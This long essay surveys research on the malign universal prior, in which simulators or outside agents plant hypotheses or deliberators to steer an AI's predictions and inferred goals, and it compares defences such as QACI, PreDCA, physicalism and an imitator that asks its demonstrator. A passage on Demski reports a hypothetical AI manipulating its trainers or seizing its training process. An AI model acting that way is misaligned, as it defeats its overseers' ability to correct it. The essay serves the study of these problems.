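In the earlier example, the real world had a weight of 2⁻²⁶⁰, so the AI can make at most 260 mistakes, however long it keeps predicting. Once only the real world and simulators with a lead of 2⁴⁰ remain, it can make at most 40 more. If all the simulators interfere at the same moment, one mistake exposes them all.

The bound limits how many mistakes the AI makes but not how much harm they do. A commenter on Wyeth's post defended a computable version of the prior that has a similar bound and considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Another replied that a program with goals of its own can stay well within that bound. Such a program can predict accurately and save its few errors for when they matter. It can also make false predictions about the results of actions that the AI is unlikely to take, because nobody will check them. The second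 commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound would rule such programs out.

If nobody runs a deliberation, nobody will ever check the AI's predictions about it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a more favorable case. A person thinks for a year in a sealed room and then produces some bits, which the AI must predict in advance. At the end of the year, the makers feed the real bits to the AI. If a planted hypothesis predicted a 1 where the person wrote a 0, the AI drops it, although people may have acted on the false prediction in the meantime. With a deliberation-based target, the AI never receives the real bits. It could predict every observation correctly for a billion years while serving the wrong person, and the bound would still hold.

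The makers might test the AI on deliberations short enough to run. They could ask it what the recorded woman would conclude after an hour, then let her think for an hour and compare the answers. This would catch honest mistakes, but an outside agent would make its planted deliberator agree with her in every test the makers could run and disagree only about conclusions they cannot check.

Seeing the results of its choices does not help an agent much against threats either. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant noted that a simulated agent learns something when a promised reward fails to arrive. A threat can stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether anyone would have carried it out. Another participant added that discovering a broken promise may come too late if the agent has already handed over all its power.

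#### Refusal

In her remarks on simulators, Kosoy addresses the two kinds of attack separately. The atheist prior is meant to prevent false beliefs, while she recommends that people who study potential simulators precommit to not accepting blackmail. Such a precommitment can protect a deliberator from many threats, but not all.

Some 2025 comments on Wyeth's post tried to extend this defence to the malign prior. One commenter thought the problem might lie in decision theory, because simulators invade an AI's prior only if the AI would act as though they had. The AI could then keep them out by refusing to do what they want.

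The participant expressed the idea in symbols. Let *A* be the AI, *M* a simulator with different goals, and *O* everything the AI has observed. Let *q* be the real world and *q′* the world in which *M* simulates those observations to influence *A*. The prior is malign if

*p*(*q* | *O*) < *p*(*q′* | *O*).

But *M* runs the simulation only if it expects to gain influence. Now let *L* be the supposition that *A* takes no account of the simulation when it decides what to do. Under this supposition *M* has nothing to gain, so

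*p*(*q′* | *O*, *L*) = 0 < *p*(*q* | *O*, *L*).

The idea fits the universal prior because an AI's policy can affect what a civilization inside a program does, even though it cannot change the program's length. If the civilization predicts that the AI will refuse, it may not simulate the AI's observations. In that case the program no longer fits the data, and the AI drops it.

Another commenter asked where the AI would get its picture of the decision problem. It needs beliefs about the world before it can reason about who is trying to influence it, and those beliefs come from the prior. To the AI, a malign hypothesis looks like its own prediction that most of its available actions will turn out terribly. The AI cannot decide to ignore its beliefs on the grounds that someone is manipulating them, because that is also a belief. The two did not settle the question, partly because nobody has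 a complete formal account of reasoning from suppositions like *L*.

Refusal is harder still for an AI with a deliberation-based target. An AI that wants forests knows that making paperclips would be a concession, but an AI that mistakes the planted deliberator for the real one thinks that paperclips are its goal and would see no demand to refuse. If it adopted a policy of refusing to serve people who might be planted, it would also have to refuse the woman its makers recorded whenever she seemed suspicious. The policy can deter an outside agent only if the AI can tell the planted deliberator from the real one, which is the problem the policy was supposed to solve.

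### A simulation argument without the universal prior

Matolcsi thinks most of the debate about short programs is a distraction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory, and people must choose between going to war and giving in. For each option, they ask the Oracle whether their President will approve, ten years from now, of how they handled the crisis.

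By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war, and the President would be glad. But the Oracle notices that short simulations of an Oracle facing an important question take very little computing power. There might be millions of them for every real case, and an obvious reason to run them is to influence real Oracles. The Oracle works out which values are common among civilizations that might do this and finds that the aliens' values are more typical than humanity's. It therefore expects the simulators to show it an approving President if it recommends surrender and a disapproving one if it recommends war, so it tells the humans to surrender.

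The Oracle goes wrong even if no one specifies a programming language or measures a pointer. According to Matolcsi, the universal prior is needed only if the universe is infinite, because the AI must then weight infinitely many real and simulated Oracles. Simulators in a simple universe then take the place of simulators with a lot of computing power, and a single simulation in an easily described location can count for as much as many simulations. Otherwise, as far as he can tell, the arguments are the same.

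Wyeth, who was still skeptical of the malign prior, called this a correct generalization. He liked that it made clear the original argument had never been based on reliable calculations either. The generalization also makes the argument harder to refute. Even if someone proved that short programs cannot contain influential civilizations, an AI might still think it was in a simulation because civilizations in universes like its own run so many of them.

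Other commenters doubted that the Oracle could learn what its simulators want. One argued that a simulator is no more likely to be on one side than the other, so the Oracle might just as well be in a simulation run by victorious humans. Another objected that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with every observation and every set of values, so it provides no evidence about any of them. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power could probably learn at least something about the distribution. He also argued that all possible simulators would like humanity to hand power to an AI that estimates what simulators want and serves those values. Because they all share this interest, their opposing demands do not cancel it out.

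His main remedy is to ask for expected values instead of probabilities. If the world is real, large parts of a universe depend on the decision about the war, but in a simulation that takes little compute, the decision affects only what the simulators have provided. He gives a decent probability to being in a short simulation himself, one that will end with a message of thanks in the sky. By the same reasoning, he would turn down a $100 bet on seeing that message, because the money would be worthless if he won.

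This remedy also protects the AI whose written goal is to grow forests. It works for the Oracle's human users because they already know that they want to keep their territory. But an AI with a planted deliberator would do the expected-value calculation faithfully and still fill the Earth with paperclips. So even if Matolcsi is right that the universal prior is only a special case, his solution to the general problem does not cover AIs that must infer their goals.

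He also says that simulators who promise something valuable in the outside world are offering a fair deal that should influence the AI's decisions. That is reasonable when the AI can compare the offer with the goals it already has. But the outside agent behind a planted deliberator does not have to offer anything, because it has replaced the values the AI would use to judge an offer.

One commenter suggested instead giving the Oracle the goal of answering its makers accurately in the real world, so that it would not care how well it performed in simulations. The equivalent for a deliberation-based target would be an AI that cares only about the deliberation its real makers defined. The makers intended this all along, but the AI can do it only if it can work out which makers are real.

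Matolcsi admits that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the intermediate term, because more ordinary problems make a truthful Oracle hard to build and its predictions dangerous to act on.

### Judging how a conclusion came about

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Abram Demski (2025) proposes that an AI aim for legitimate reasoning, meaning reasoning that people ought to trust. This target depends on how a conclusion is reached. He presents it as a variation on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer.

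He begins with a weaker notion, endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a statement *x* if learning his probability for *x* would lead her to adopt it:

*P*ₐₗᵢ𝒸ₑ(*x* | *P*_Bob(*x*) = *p*) = *p*

If Bob thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rain, and Alice would also say 70 percent after learning this, she endorses his forecast. But she might trust Bob less when he is drunk, and she can be wrong about when to trust him. An AI that tried to maximize her endorsement would probably find some odd case where she trusts an opinion she shouldn't. Demski reserves "legitimacy" for what Alice ought to endorse, whether or not she does.

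Demski illustrates the difference with an AI that fully trusts whatever its trainers will teach it later. If it predicts that on Wednesday they will say it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. This is useful because people can in effect send advice back to their earlier selves. But the AI may also see that it could manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation. If it treats all future feedback as correct, it will give that approval as much weight as any other. He wants the AI to accept only feedback it judges legitimate, which excludes feedback it obtained by manipulating people or taking over the training process.

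An AI with a deliberation-based target also takes advice from people whose thinking it does not control. A test of legitimacy could make it reject a conclusion that the deliberators reached only because an outside agent had threatened them, even if the AI had predicted that conclusion perfectly. A better prior could not do this, because the AI's beliefs are already correct. The test might also exclude a planted deliberator, if the AI could find out that someone had designed her to reach a particular conclusion.

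Demski does not expect a simple definition of legitimacy. He lists dozens of features that might count toward it, such as valid logic, credible assumptions and the absence of any motive to reach a particular conclusion. He thinks the universal prior captures something important about good reasoning, but it leaves open the choice of programming language, and the malign prior arguments show that this choice can matter. He therefore wants people and AIs to improve their understanding of legitimacy together, so that an approximately legitimate process tends to correct its own errors. He concedes that a standard that excludes most ways of manipulating people but misses a few could still lead to catastrophe.

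One commenter doubted that such a process would settle on a single answer. People have conflicting ideas about what makes reasoning legitimate, and using those ideas to resolve the conflicts between them could lead to very different conclusions. Another commenter wanted reasoning to become more legitimate as people do more of it. In a deliberation exposed to outside agents, it might become less legitimate, because a deliberator who thinks for longer has more chances to meet someone who wants to influence her.

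A third commenter argued that logical reasoning can be malign in the same way as a prior. Someone who reasons correctly about hostile agents will discover how they would behave and what persuasive arguments they would make, and those discoveries can influence decisions that the agents should have no say in. She might also predict her own decision before making it, and then go along with the prediction. The commenter would still let one part of an AI explore such thoughts, as long as its designers kept the results away from any parts that could be harmed by them.

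A group of deliberators could divide the work similarly, with some studying outside agents in isolation while the rest decided on the utility function. But the researchers' work would be useless unless they reported something. If they passed on only what the others needed to make good decisions, they would first have to judge which of their discoveries were information and which were attempts at influence. By then, they would have spent more time than anyone else with the agents who made those attempts.

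## 2021 to 2023: rules for telling the real deliberation from a planted one

A rule that rejects every simulation would reject the real deliberator along with the planted ones, so researchers looked for more specific rules. One design identifies a person through files on her computer. Another has the AI look for whoever caused it to exist. A third has the AI question a living person whenever its best models of her disagree.

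Three kinds of outside agent serve as test cases for these designs. A latecomer lives in our universe and acts after the AI has started, for example by filling distant planets with fake records of the deliberation. A simulator lives in another hypothesized universe and simulates an Earth with its own AI, its own makers and a planted deliberator. An extortionist threatens the real deliberators instead of faking anything.

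### A question on Monday and an answer on Friday

In 2023, Leake and Persson of the research group Orthogonal published a formal version of the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Suppose a woman's computer produces a file of random data on Monday. The file stands in for a question, and by Friday she has written an answer file. The AI starts on Saturday. Its goal depends on what she would have written if Monday's file had contained a real question, such as "What is a good way to score the AI's possible actions?" Her answer must be a mathematical function that scores every action from 0 to 1.

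Five days is a short time to settle an AI's goal, but her answer can refer to further intervals. She could write a formula that means "whatever I would have answered if Monday's file had contained these notes". The version of her who receives the notes can do the same, so the deliberation can continue through any number of hypothetical weeks.

QACI begins with files, whereas Christiano's 2012 construction began with a model of a brain. The AI has to locate the question, the answer and itself in a hypothesized world. A location includes the place and time, how matter encodes the file (for example, as charges in a memory chip), and what the world would look like with a different file there. The AI might give one location a weight of 40 percent and another 25 percent.

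In simplified notation, each possible scoring *u* gets the weight

*W*(*u*) = Σ Ω(*α*) · *K*(*ξ*) · *L*(*μ*₁) · *L*(*μ*₂) · *L*(*q*) · *N*(*u*)

The sum covers every hypothesized universe and every set of locations in which the question comes before *μ*₂. The AI looks for an action that does well on a combination of all the scorings.

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ω(*α*) | The weight of a universe that starts in state *α*. Simple starting states get more. |
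| *K*(*ξ*) | The simplicity of background information that all the searches share, such as how one laptop stores data. |
| *L*(*μ*₁) | How easily a program can find a large file of observations that the makers recorded before the question. |
| *L*(*μ*₂) | The same for a second file, which they recorded after the question and before starting the AI. |
| *L*(*q*) | The same for the question file. |
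| *N*(*u*) | The share of the woman's possible answers, in that universe, that evaluate to *u*. |

The two observation files help the AI identify which world it is in. The shares *N*(*u*) add up to 1 in every universe where an answer can be found, so a universe isn't penalized if its answer is hard to locate once the AI has found the other files.

Each *L* is itself a sum over pairs of programs. One program, *f*, takes a complete state of the world and splits it into the file and everything else. The other, *g*, puts a different file back. For a file *b*,

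*L*(*b*) = Σ *K*(*f*, *g*) · *δ*(*ω*) · average of [*S* / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)]

*K*(*f*, *g*) gives more weight to programs that are simple given the shared information *ξ*. *δ*(*ω*) is the weight of the world-state *ω* that contains the file, and it falls with the square of the time needed to reach that state. *S* measures how much history the original world shares with the altered one, and so penalizes programs that would have to rewrite the past to change a file. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the running times of the two programs. The average is over all the files that *g* could put in place of *b*.

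### Fakes made after the AI starts

QACI distinguishes two ways to get a location wrong. In a naive mislocation, the programs find something that isn't the file, so changing it produces garbage. In an adversarial mislocation, an agent has arranged its part of the world to attract as much of the location weight as it can. The agent might be a distant civilization or the AI itself, which could plant answers that are easy for it to satisfy.

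The original defence relies on timing. The AI first finds the earliest point at which it exists, then considers only questions and answers from before that point. If it starts on Saturday, an outside agent can't affect the goal by planting fake answer files from Sunday onward, however many there are or however convincing they look.

The 2023 formula requires the question to come before *μ*₂, but it doesn't require the answer to come before the AI. Instead, for each pair of programs, it counts only the world-states with the most weight, which are usually the earliest ones where the pair works. A program that reads laptops will find the woman's file on Friday and ignore any laptop that a latecomer builds in 2050. But a latecomer could write its fake answer in giant clumps of matter. A very simple program could read the clumps but find nothing on the woman's laptop, so the fake would be the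 earliest answer it found.

The shared information *ξ* also helps protect the real answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the program that reads the real answer from the laptop has a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰, and the program that reads the fake from the clumps has a weight of 2⁻²⁰. The real answer comes five days after the question and the fake comes 25 years after it. Because the fake takes about 1,800 times as long, it loses a factor of about 3 million, or nearly 2²², but it still leads by a factor of more than 2¹⁸. However, the AI has already used the laptop to find the question, so *ξ* describes how the laptop stores data. If this raises the weight of the laptop program to 2⁻²⁵, the real answer leads by about 100,000 to one. This is a good defence against late fakes, though a less certain one than banning late answers outright.

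The formula also requires a signature. A valid answer file must begin with a hash, a string calculated from the answer and the question together that takes a lot of computing to produce. The signature makes a program very unlikely to mistake random data, or the answer to a different question, for the answer it is searching for, though one reader called it an unorthodox choice and could see no purpose for it. But the signature uses no secret key, so a latecomer who knows the question and has enough computing power can correctly sign a fake answer.

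### A simulated Earth with its own Saturday

The simulator can pass every test of timing. On its Earth, the question appears on Monday, the planted woman answers on Friday, and the AI starts on Saturday. Nothing earlier exists in the simulator's universe that the rule would select instead. The rule would exclude a simulated Earth built later in our own universe, because the real AI came first, but it provides no way to order events in different universes.

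It also requires treating each universe as a separate hypothesis. A single program could run every possible universe side by side, and the first AI to appear in that program might be a simulated one. Partly for this reason, QACI's designers leaned toward giving each universe its own program.

The simulator's success then depends on the weight comparison that Christiano and his critics debated, with somewhat different penalties. In one version of the formula, adding a bit to a universe's starting data cuts its weight to about a quarter. If the simulator's universe needs 10 fewer bits than ours, its weight rises by a factor of about a million. If it takes 1,000 times as many steps to produce the observation files, its weight falls by about the same factor. The running-time penalty in *L* has little effect on this comparison, since it applies to the programs that read and replace files and not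 to the universe that evolved the simulator. The simulator can also store its files where a simple program will find them.

Leake and Persson knew of this danger and considered having the woman's answer define a utility function over whole worlds. They hoped the AI would then notice how little it could affect from inside what they called "hijacked sims". But they did not know how to make this work, or whether it would help much. It would fail anyway against a planted woman who also cares about the real Earth.

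The last step combines the scorings. If the formula takes a weighted average, a planted scoring with 60 percent of the weight will override a real one with 40 percent whenever they disagree completely. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 at least keeps a planted woman from exaggerating how much she cares. Leake and Persson suggest a possible alternative, a bargaining method called Rose, which should make threats between the scorings harder. They mark both choices as tentative.

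Neither choice protects the woman from an extortionist. During a single week, she is probably safer than Christiano's deliberator because she has no unlimited computer on which to study other universes. But her answer can specify a computation of any size and pass the result to the next hypothetical week. Once the chain of weeks includes a search through other universes, somebody in it may discover a threat and give in, and her answer will still have the right location, date and signature.

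### Looking for the people who made the AI

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (2022), short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, does not need a file or a hypothetical week. A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The woman who pressed the start button is one, and so is her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. Distant aliens may also qualify, since they could have invaded Earth long ago.

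The classification step has to narrow this group down to the people the AI should serve. It could require an agent's actions to affect the AI very quickly, as they do when someone is in the same room. It could also use a rough model of human thinking to exclude non-human agents. The AI then infers what the remaining people wanted, based on what they did before it existed, and pursues that. It cannot make its task easier by changing their wishes, because only their past actions count.

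To infer a goal, the AI compares what a person did with what random behavior would have achieved. A possible goal *U* gets a weight proportional to

2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵁ⁾ / *P*(*U*)

where *K*(*U*) is the length of the goal's description in bits and *P*(*U*) is the probability that a random policy would serve the goal at least as well as the person did. Suppose a woman waters her garden through a dry summer.

| Possible goal | Length | Probability that random behavior does as well | Weight |
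|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the garden alive | 10 bits | 1 in 2¹⁰ | 1 |
| Be content with almost anything | 5 bits | 1 in 2 | 1/16 |
| Behave exactly as this woman's brain would | 40 bits | 1 in 2³⁰ | 1/1,024 |

The garden goal wins because it is fairly simple and her behavior serves it unusually well. But one commenter pointed out that the result can change if all sequences of actions are assumed to be equally likely. After a longer record, the chance of matching her behavior at random might be only 1 in 2⁶⁰. A copy of her brain would still take 40 bits to describe, so the third goal's weight would rise to 2²⁰, or about a million. The AI would conclude that she wants only to act like herself. A better choice is to make simple policies more likely than complicated ones. A policy with a 40-bit description would then come up about once in 2⁴⁰ tries, however long the record, and the third goal's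 weight would stay near 1.

PreDCA gives up one benefit of a deliberation-based target, which is the chance for the woman to think for longer and change her mind. The AI instead uses whatever goals best explain her life so far. According to a summary of the protocol, one of its requirements is that an AI that maximizes what present people want must still leave room for their morals to develop.

### An AI without a privileged point of view

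An ordinary theoretical agent cannot look for its makers, because it treats its own existence as given. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) tried to remove both this limitation and the weakness that simulators exploit. They call the ordinary agent Cartesian, because its theory sharply separates the agent from the world. A Cartesian agent has to predict its own observations, so each of its hypotheses needs bridge rules, which translate fundamental physics into, say, the pixels of one camera. Bridge rules are a form of pointer, and they can be longer than the laws of physics.

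Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment research, interviewed Kosoy about the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Kosoy gave the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. A Cartesian AI might seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black. "All pixels black" is a very short description from the AI's point of view, so the extra rule makes the hypothesis only slightly longer. A physicist would see no reason for the laws of nature to change because one camera was covered.

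A physicalist agent describes the universe without reference to itself, then looks for places where its own code is running. A program runs in a universe if the universe would look different had the program given a different output. Suppose the AI's code receives an image of a red room and decides whether to raise a robot's left or right arm. If the decision would change the world a hypothesis describes, the code runs in that world with that image, and the hypothesis predicts that the AI will see a red room. Otherwise, it makes no such prediction.

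This requires the agent to be uncertain about what its own code will do. Infra-Bayesianism, the older half of the theory, represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected outcome across the set. It can then reason about a world that includes itself and is too large for it to describe completely.

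The theory weakens simulation hypotheses in two ways. First, the number of copies no longer matters, so a simulator gains nothing by running a trillion Earths instead of one. Kosoy told Filan that a universe either runs the agent with a given input or does not, perhaps with some probability in between. She doubts that copies can be counted, since nobody can say whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors contains one AI or two.

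Second, the simulator loses the advantage of a short pointer, which gave it a lead of 2⁴⁰ in the earlier numerical example. If an agent can find itself by its code, neither hypothesis needs a pointer to the agent. Simulators would still lead by about 1,000 to one if their physics took 10 fewer bits to describe than ours.

Kosoy hopes to prove a stronger conjecture, that physicalist agents in one universe would have to agree because none of them treats its own point of view as special. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies that rational agents with the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Kosoy regards the malign prior as a failure of this kind of agreement, because the AI concludes that it is in a simulation while people with the same evidence do not. She also thinks that some Cartesian agents with access to a computer might discover physicalism by themselves, which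 would remove part of the problem without a special design.

### PreDCA and the three outsiders

A latecomer has great difficulty posing as a precursor, because it could not have prevented the creation of an AI that already existed. PreDCA also cannot count an agent as a precursor if that agent exists only because of the AI's own choices, so the AI cannot create a more convenient agent to serve. A latecomer could still destroy records of the woman's life or plant false ones. When a critic raised this problem, a defender of PreDCA replied that physical events leave so many traces that a sufficiently capable AI would work out the truth. The critic asked whether anyone could prove that enough traces would survive, especially if someone blew up a lot of things at once.

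The simulator is harder to exclude because it did cause the simulated AI to exist. The classification step has to reject it for being inhuman or too remote. Another critic worried that a simulator could change the simulation until the simulator, rather than the woman, counted as close to the AI. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to match everything the AI sees, so it must compute how the AI and the woman react to each other. The simulator cannot weaken that connection without revealing itself.

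Her answer would stop a simulator that wants to take the woman's place itself, but not one that plants a different woman, because it can make that woman's connection to the AI as close as it likes. The planted woman is human, is in the room, and starts the AI. For the AI to infer a different goal, she needs to differ from the real woman only in parts of her past that left no trace the AI can check. PreDCA's protection against her depends mainly on whether physicalism makes her whole universe improbable.

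The woman's goals come from her life before the AI, so an extortionist has no long deliberation to interfere with, and she knew too little then about agents in other universes to respond to their threats. An extortionist could still threaten the AI that pursues those goals. The theory's mathematics imposes a monotonicity principle, under which an agent must never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. Kosoy concedes that, under this principle, creating another, disconnected world can never make things worse and the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome.

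An outside agent could not sway such an AI by threatening to create millions of suffering people, because the AI could not regard their existence as worse than nothing. This immunity would come from ignoring something most people care about. A reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. In a review about a year after publication, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical claim. She still considered PreDCA the most promising approach to alignment she knew of.

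Other critics objected that PreDCA assumes away much of the difficulty, because it describes what an ideal AI would conclude, while a real AI has to search for hypotheses and plans with limited computing power. That search might produce, and then favor, a program with aims of its own. One defender agreed that PreDCA still needed a theory of learning strong enough to rule this out. Kosoy argued more generally that a great variety of possible attacks doesn't make defense impossible, since cryptographers have protocols that withstand every attack of a specified kind. PreDCA does not yet have a proof of security, as those protocols do.

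Kosoy has continued to develop the approach. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and still described it as hypothesized. A later reviewer of the agenda guessed that some variant could eventually lead to an AI with a proof of alignment, given assumptions about human psychology, but expected better ideas to come along. The reviewer had previously thought that acausal attacks looked more like an AI being stupid than misaligned. Kosoy's later work includes lectures from 2024 and research in the underlying theory of learning, on learners that may give several answers at once.

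### Asking the person

QACI and PreDCA both try to identify the right person from evidence. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an AI that can ask the person directly. This AI, the imitator, takes over a job from her, the demonstrator, and tries to choose actions as she would. Earlier formal work had assumed that the learner could restart its environment after each attempt. This imitator cannot, so one serious mistake could change everything that follows.

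The imitator keeps many models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight that depends on how well it has predicted her. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a leading set. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives to that action.
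3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action herself.

Suppose three leading models predict whether a woman will approve a payment. They put the chance that she approves at 90, 80 and 20 percent, and the chance that she refuses at 10, 20 and 80 percent. The imitator approves 20 percent of the time, refuses 10 percent of the time, and asks her the remaining 70 percent. If the third model drops out of the leading set, the imitator approves 80 percent of the time, refuses 10 percent, and asks her 10 percent.

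This caution works well against a simulator. Suppose a planted model has 99.9 percent of the weight and the true one has 0.1 percent. The planted model has predicted everything correctly so far, but now it predicts that she would hand over control of the company, which she would never do. With *α* set to 1 in 10,000, the true model is still in the leading set. No action is possible under both models, so the imitator asks her. She refuses, and the planted model loses all its weight. Kosoy told Filan that simulators could defeat even an AI that only makes forecasts, by waiting to deviate until one forecast with irreversible consequences. This imitator would ask her before acting on such a forecast.

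As long as the true model stays in the leading set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the woman would be. If she makes a certain mistake 1 percent of the time and the imitator asks her 70 percent of the time, her answers contribute 0.7 percent and the imitator's own choices contribute at most 1 percent, so the mistake happens at most 1.7 percent of the time.

### What the guarantee requires

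Let *w* be the weight of the true model at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays in the leading set forever with a probability of at least 1 − *α*/*w*. If *w* is 1 in 1,000 and *α* is 1 in 100,000, that probability is at least 99 percent. Let *θ* be the probability of asking at each step, and let |*A*| be the number of possible actions. They also prove that

expected total of *θ*³ ≤ |*A*| · *α*⁻³ · (24/*w* + 12)

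The imitator may never stop asking, but it must ask less and less often, because otherwise the total would grow without limit. While the true model remains in the leading set, the imitator's choices also get closer and closer to the woman's. An event that would have been extremely unlikely with her in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, though the bound loosens over longer periods. This last result assumes no limit on how bad the event could be.

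The bound on questions is very loose. With two possible actions and the numbers above, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the imitator could ask half the time for more than 10²⁰ steps without violating the bound. In practice, it may ask far less often. In a test on a simulated travel agency, an imitator with about half a million models learned to recommend restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped fitting their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, about 1.5 percent of the time, and no client quit.

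The proofs assume that one of the imitator's models describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this will often be unrealistic but hope that a close approximation would be enough. The designers also have to set *α* well below *w*, but the paper gives no general way to estimate *w*. If simulators led the true model by a factor of 2⁴⁰, *α* would have to be smaller than about one in a trillion, and the bound on the number of questions would be enormous.

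They suggest raising the true model's weight by having the demonstrator make every decision for an initial period. This works when the wrong models make different predictions early on, but works badly when they start out behaving almost exactly like her, as planted models would.

The strongest results also assume that the environment is fair, meaning that an action has the same effects no matter who chose it, and that the demonstrator ignores who chose earlier actions. The imitator's other weakness is that it trusts the demonstrator completely. A latecomer that takes control of her, or of the channel she answers through, in effect becomes the demonstrator. An extortionist that frightens her into a concession will get the same concession from a good imitator. However, a person on Earth is much harder to threaten from another universe than a deliberator with an unlimited computer is.

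### A question nobody can answer

The guarantee depends on a woman being able to answer the imitator's questions. She can say whether she would approve a payment today, but she can only guess what she would conclude after a million years of reflection, and that guess would not expose a planted model.

The makers could instead have the imitator carry out the deliberation itself, one thought at a time, and ask the woman whenever its models disagree about the next thought. This would turn part of the hypothetical deliberation into a real one. She could answer reliably at first, but after the imitator had worked through a thousand years of arguments, she would have to say what she would think next if she had followed them all, and she could not do so without actually following them.

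By then, the true model and a planted one might both have matched every answer she had given. When they gave different utility functions, the imitator would ask for an answer instead of choosing between them. It would not serve the planted deliberator by mistake, but it would have no goal to act on until someone answered.

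## 2024 to 2026: whether outsiders could compute and afford the attack

All of these defences assume that an outside agent could plant a deliberator if nobody stopped it. Since 2024, critics have questioned that assumption. The agent would have to understand an AI it can never contact and pick it out from an enormous number of others, and it would need a reason to try.

### Predicting a search from inside it

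In August 2024, a critic of the malign prior argument objected that it seems to require something impossible. In the argument, simulators search other worlds for people who make important decisions with the universal prior. But no machine can compute that prior, so a civilization inside a computable program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. At most, it can simulate people who use a computable substitute, such as a method that runs short programs for a limited time. The critic thought the simulators could influence the universal prior, because their own program has some weight in it, but could not work out which influence would benefit them. Although they could study the substitute, they might have no influence over it.

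One obstacle is that people who need an answer soon will favor fast programs, and a program that has to evolve a civilization before it outputs anything is extremely slow. Also, to see what effect their message will have, the simulators must simulate people whose method runs the simulators' own program, so that simulation contains a copy of their own world. Suppose the copy runs 1,000 times slower than the original, and the message is due in year 5 billion. The copy reaches that year when the original is in year 5 trillion, so the simulators learn how people respond to the message long after they have sent it.

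The critic concluded that the attack needs a gap between the computing power needed to use a prior and that needed to understand it well enough to control it. Using the universal prior amounts to searching through all programs. If the inhabitants of one program could predict the whole search, anyone could ask them for the result instead of running the search. The critic allowed that a suitable gap might exist but had not seen anyone show that it did.

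A defender replied that such gaps are everywhere, since most problems can be solved both by methods that take a lot of computation and by methods that take little. In the defender's example, a government asks ten experts for advice. One expert can gain influence by guessing which credentials the government will trust and where the other nine are weak, without hiring a second government to practice on. Someone objected that the other nine can do the same. The defender answered that the experts are then playing a game, which the best player will probably win. Another participant suggested that simulators could skip the simulation and reason in general terms about which kinds of world are common, who lives in them and what they would do.

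The critic objected that small errors can have large effects. Air has very little viscosity, for example, but an engineer who ignores that viscosity will miss the thin layer of slow air along an airplane's wing and get the forces on the wing badly wrong. The simulators' approximation of the prior contains other civilizations with rougher approximations of their own, and nobody knows whether the errors die out or grow from one level to the next. The defender replied that some chess programs play well even though they treat moves far ahead as random.

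Self-reference is another problem, because a civilization that could read a prediction of its own message could send a different one. Theorists can avoid the contradiction with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that consult it, and answers at random when no definite answer would be consistent. One participant argued that a message that depends on such a device might be noise. The defender replied that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages are consistent, the oracle has supplied 99 bits of information. The other participant still wanted a mathematical model, and nobody in the discussion produced one.

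This objection gives little protection to an AI with a deliberation-based target. The AI on Earth is a physical machine, and an agent with a much larger computer could simulate it exactly. The deliberation is too large for the AI to run, so the AI has to reason about it in the abstract, and an AI that can do this can also reason about distant civilizations. An AI that approximated the universal prior by running programs would give simulators no weight, because it could never run a program long enough for a civilization to evolve in it, but it could not estimate the deliberation either.

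The deliberator herself is better protected. The outside agent's computer is limited and hers is not, so the agent cannot simulate her reflection to the end. If each tries to simulate the other, both run into the loop. However, the agent may need to predict only her first few years, when she knows least about what is safe to simulate, and the proofs Critch describes would let the two reason about each other without simulation.

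### The price of missing information

In the debate over *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that Matolcsi's future civilization, which rewards simulated AIs for sparing humanity, could direct its offer at the AI that mattered.

If an outside agent lacks *b* bits of information about its target, it must divide its offer among 2ᵇ equally plausible candidates. Soares set 75 bits as the point at which a civilization that offers its entire universe can no longer secure a single star for the target. That corresponds to a universe of about 2⁷⁵ stars, or 40 billion trillion.

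| Missing bits | Candidates | Share for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 37 billion billion stars |
| 75 | about 40 billion trillion | 1 star |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | one 34-millionth of a star |

With 10 missing bits, the civilization can easily give the ten planets that Matolcsi has in mind. With 100, each candidate would get a little less than the mass of the Moon, even if the civilization gave everything it owns.

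Soares had in mind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which quantum events keep splitting the world into branches. People in a branch where humanity survived would have to work out which civilizations died in the others. He guessed that even after using the resources of whole stars on the question, they would still lack more than 50 bits of the information they needed, and quite possibly 1,000. If humanity survived in only one branch in a billion, that would add another 30 bits, and a total of 80 bits would leave a thirty-second of a star.

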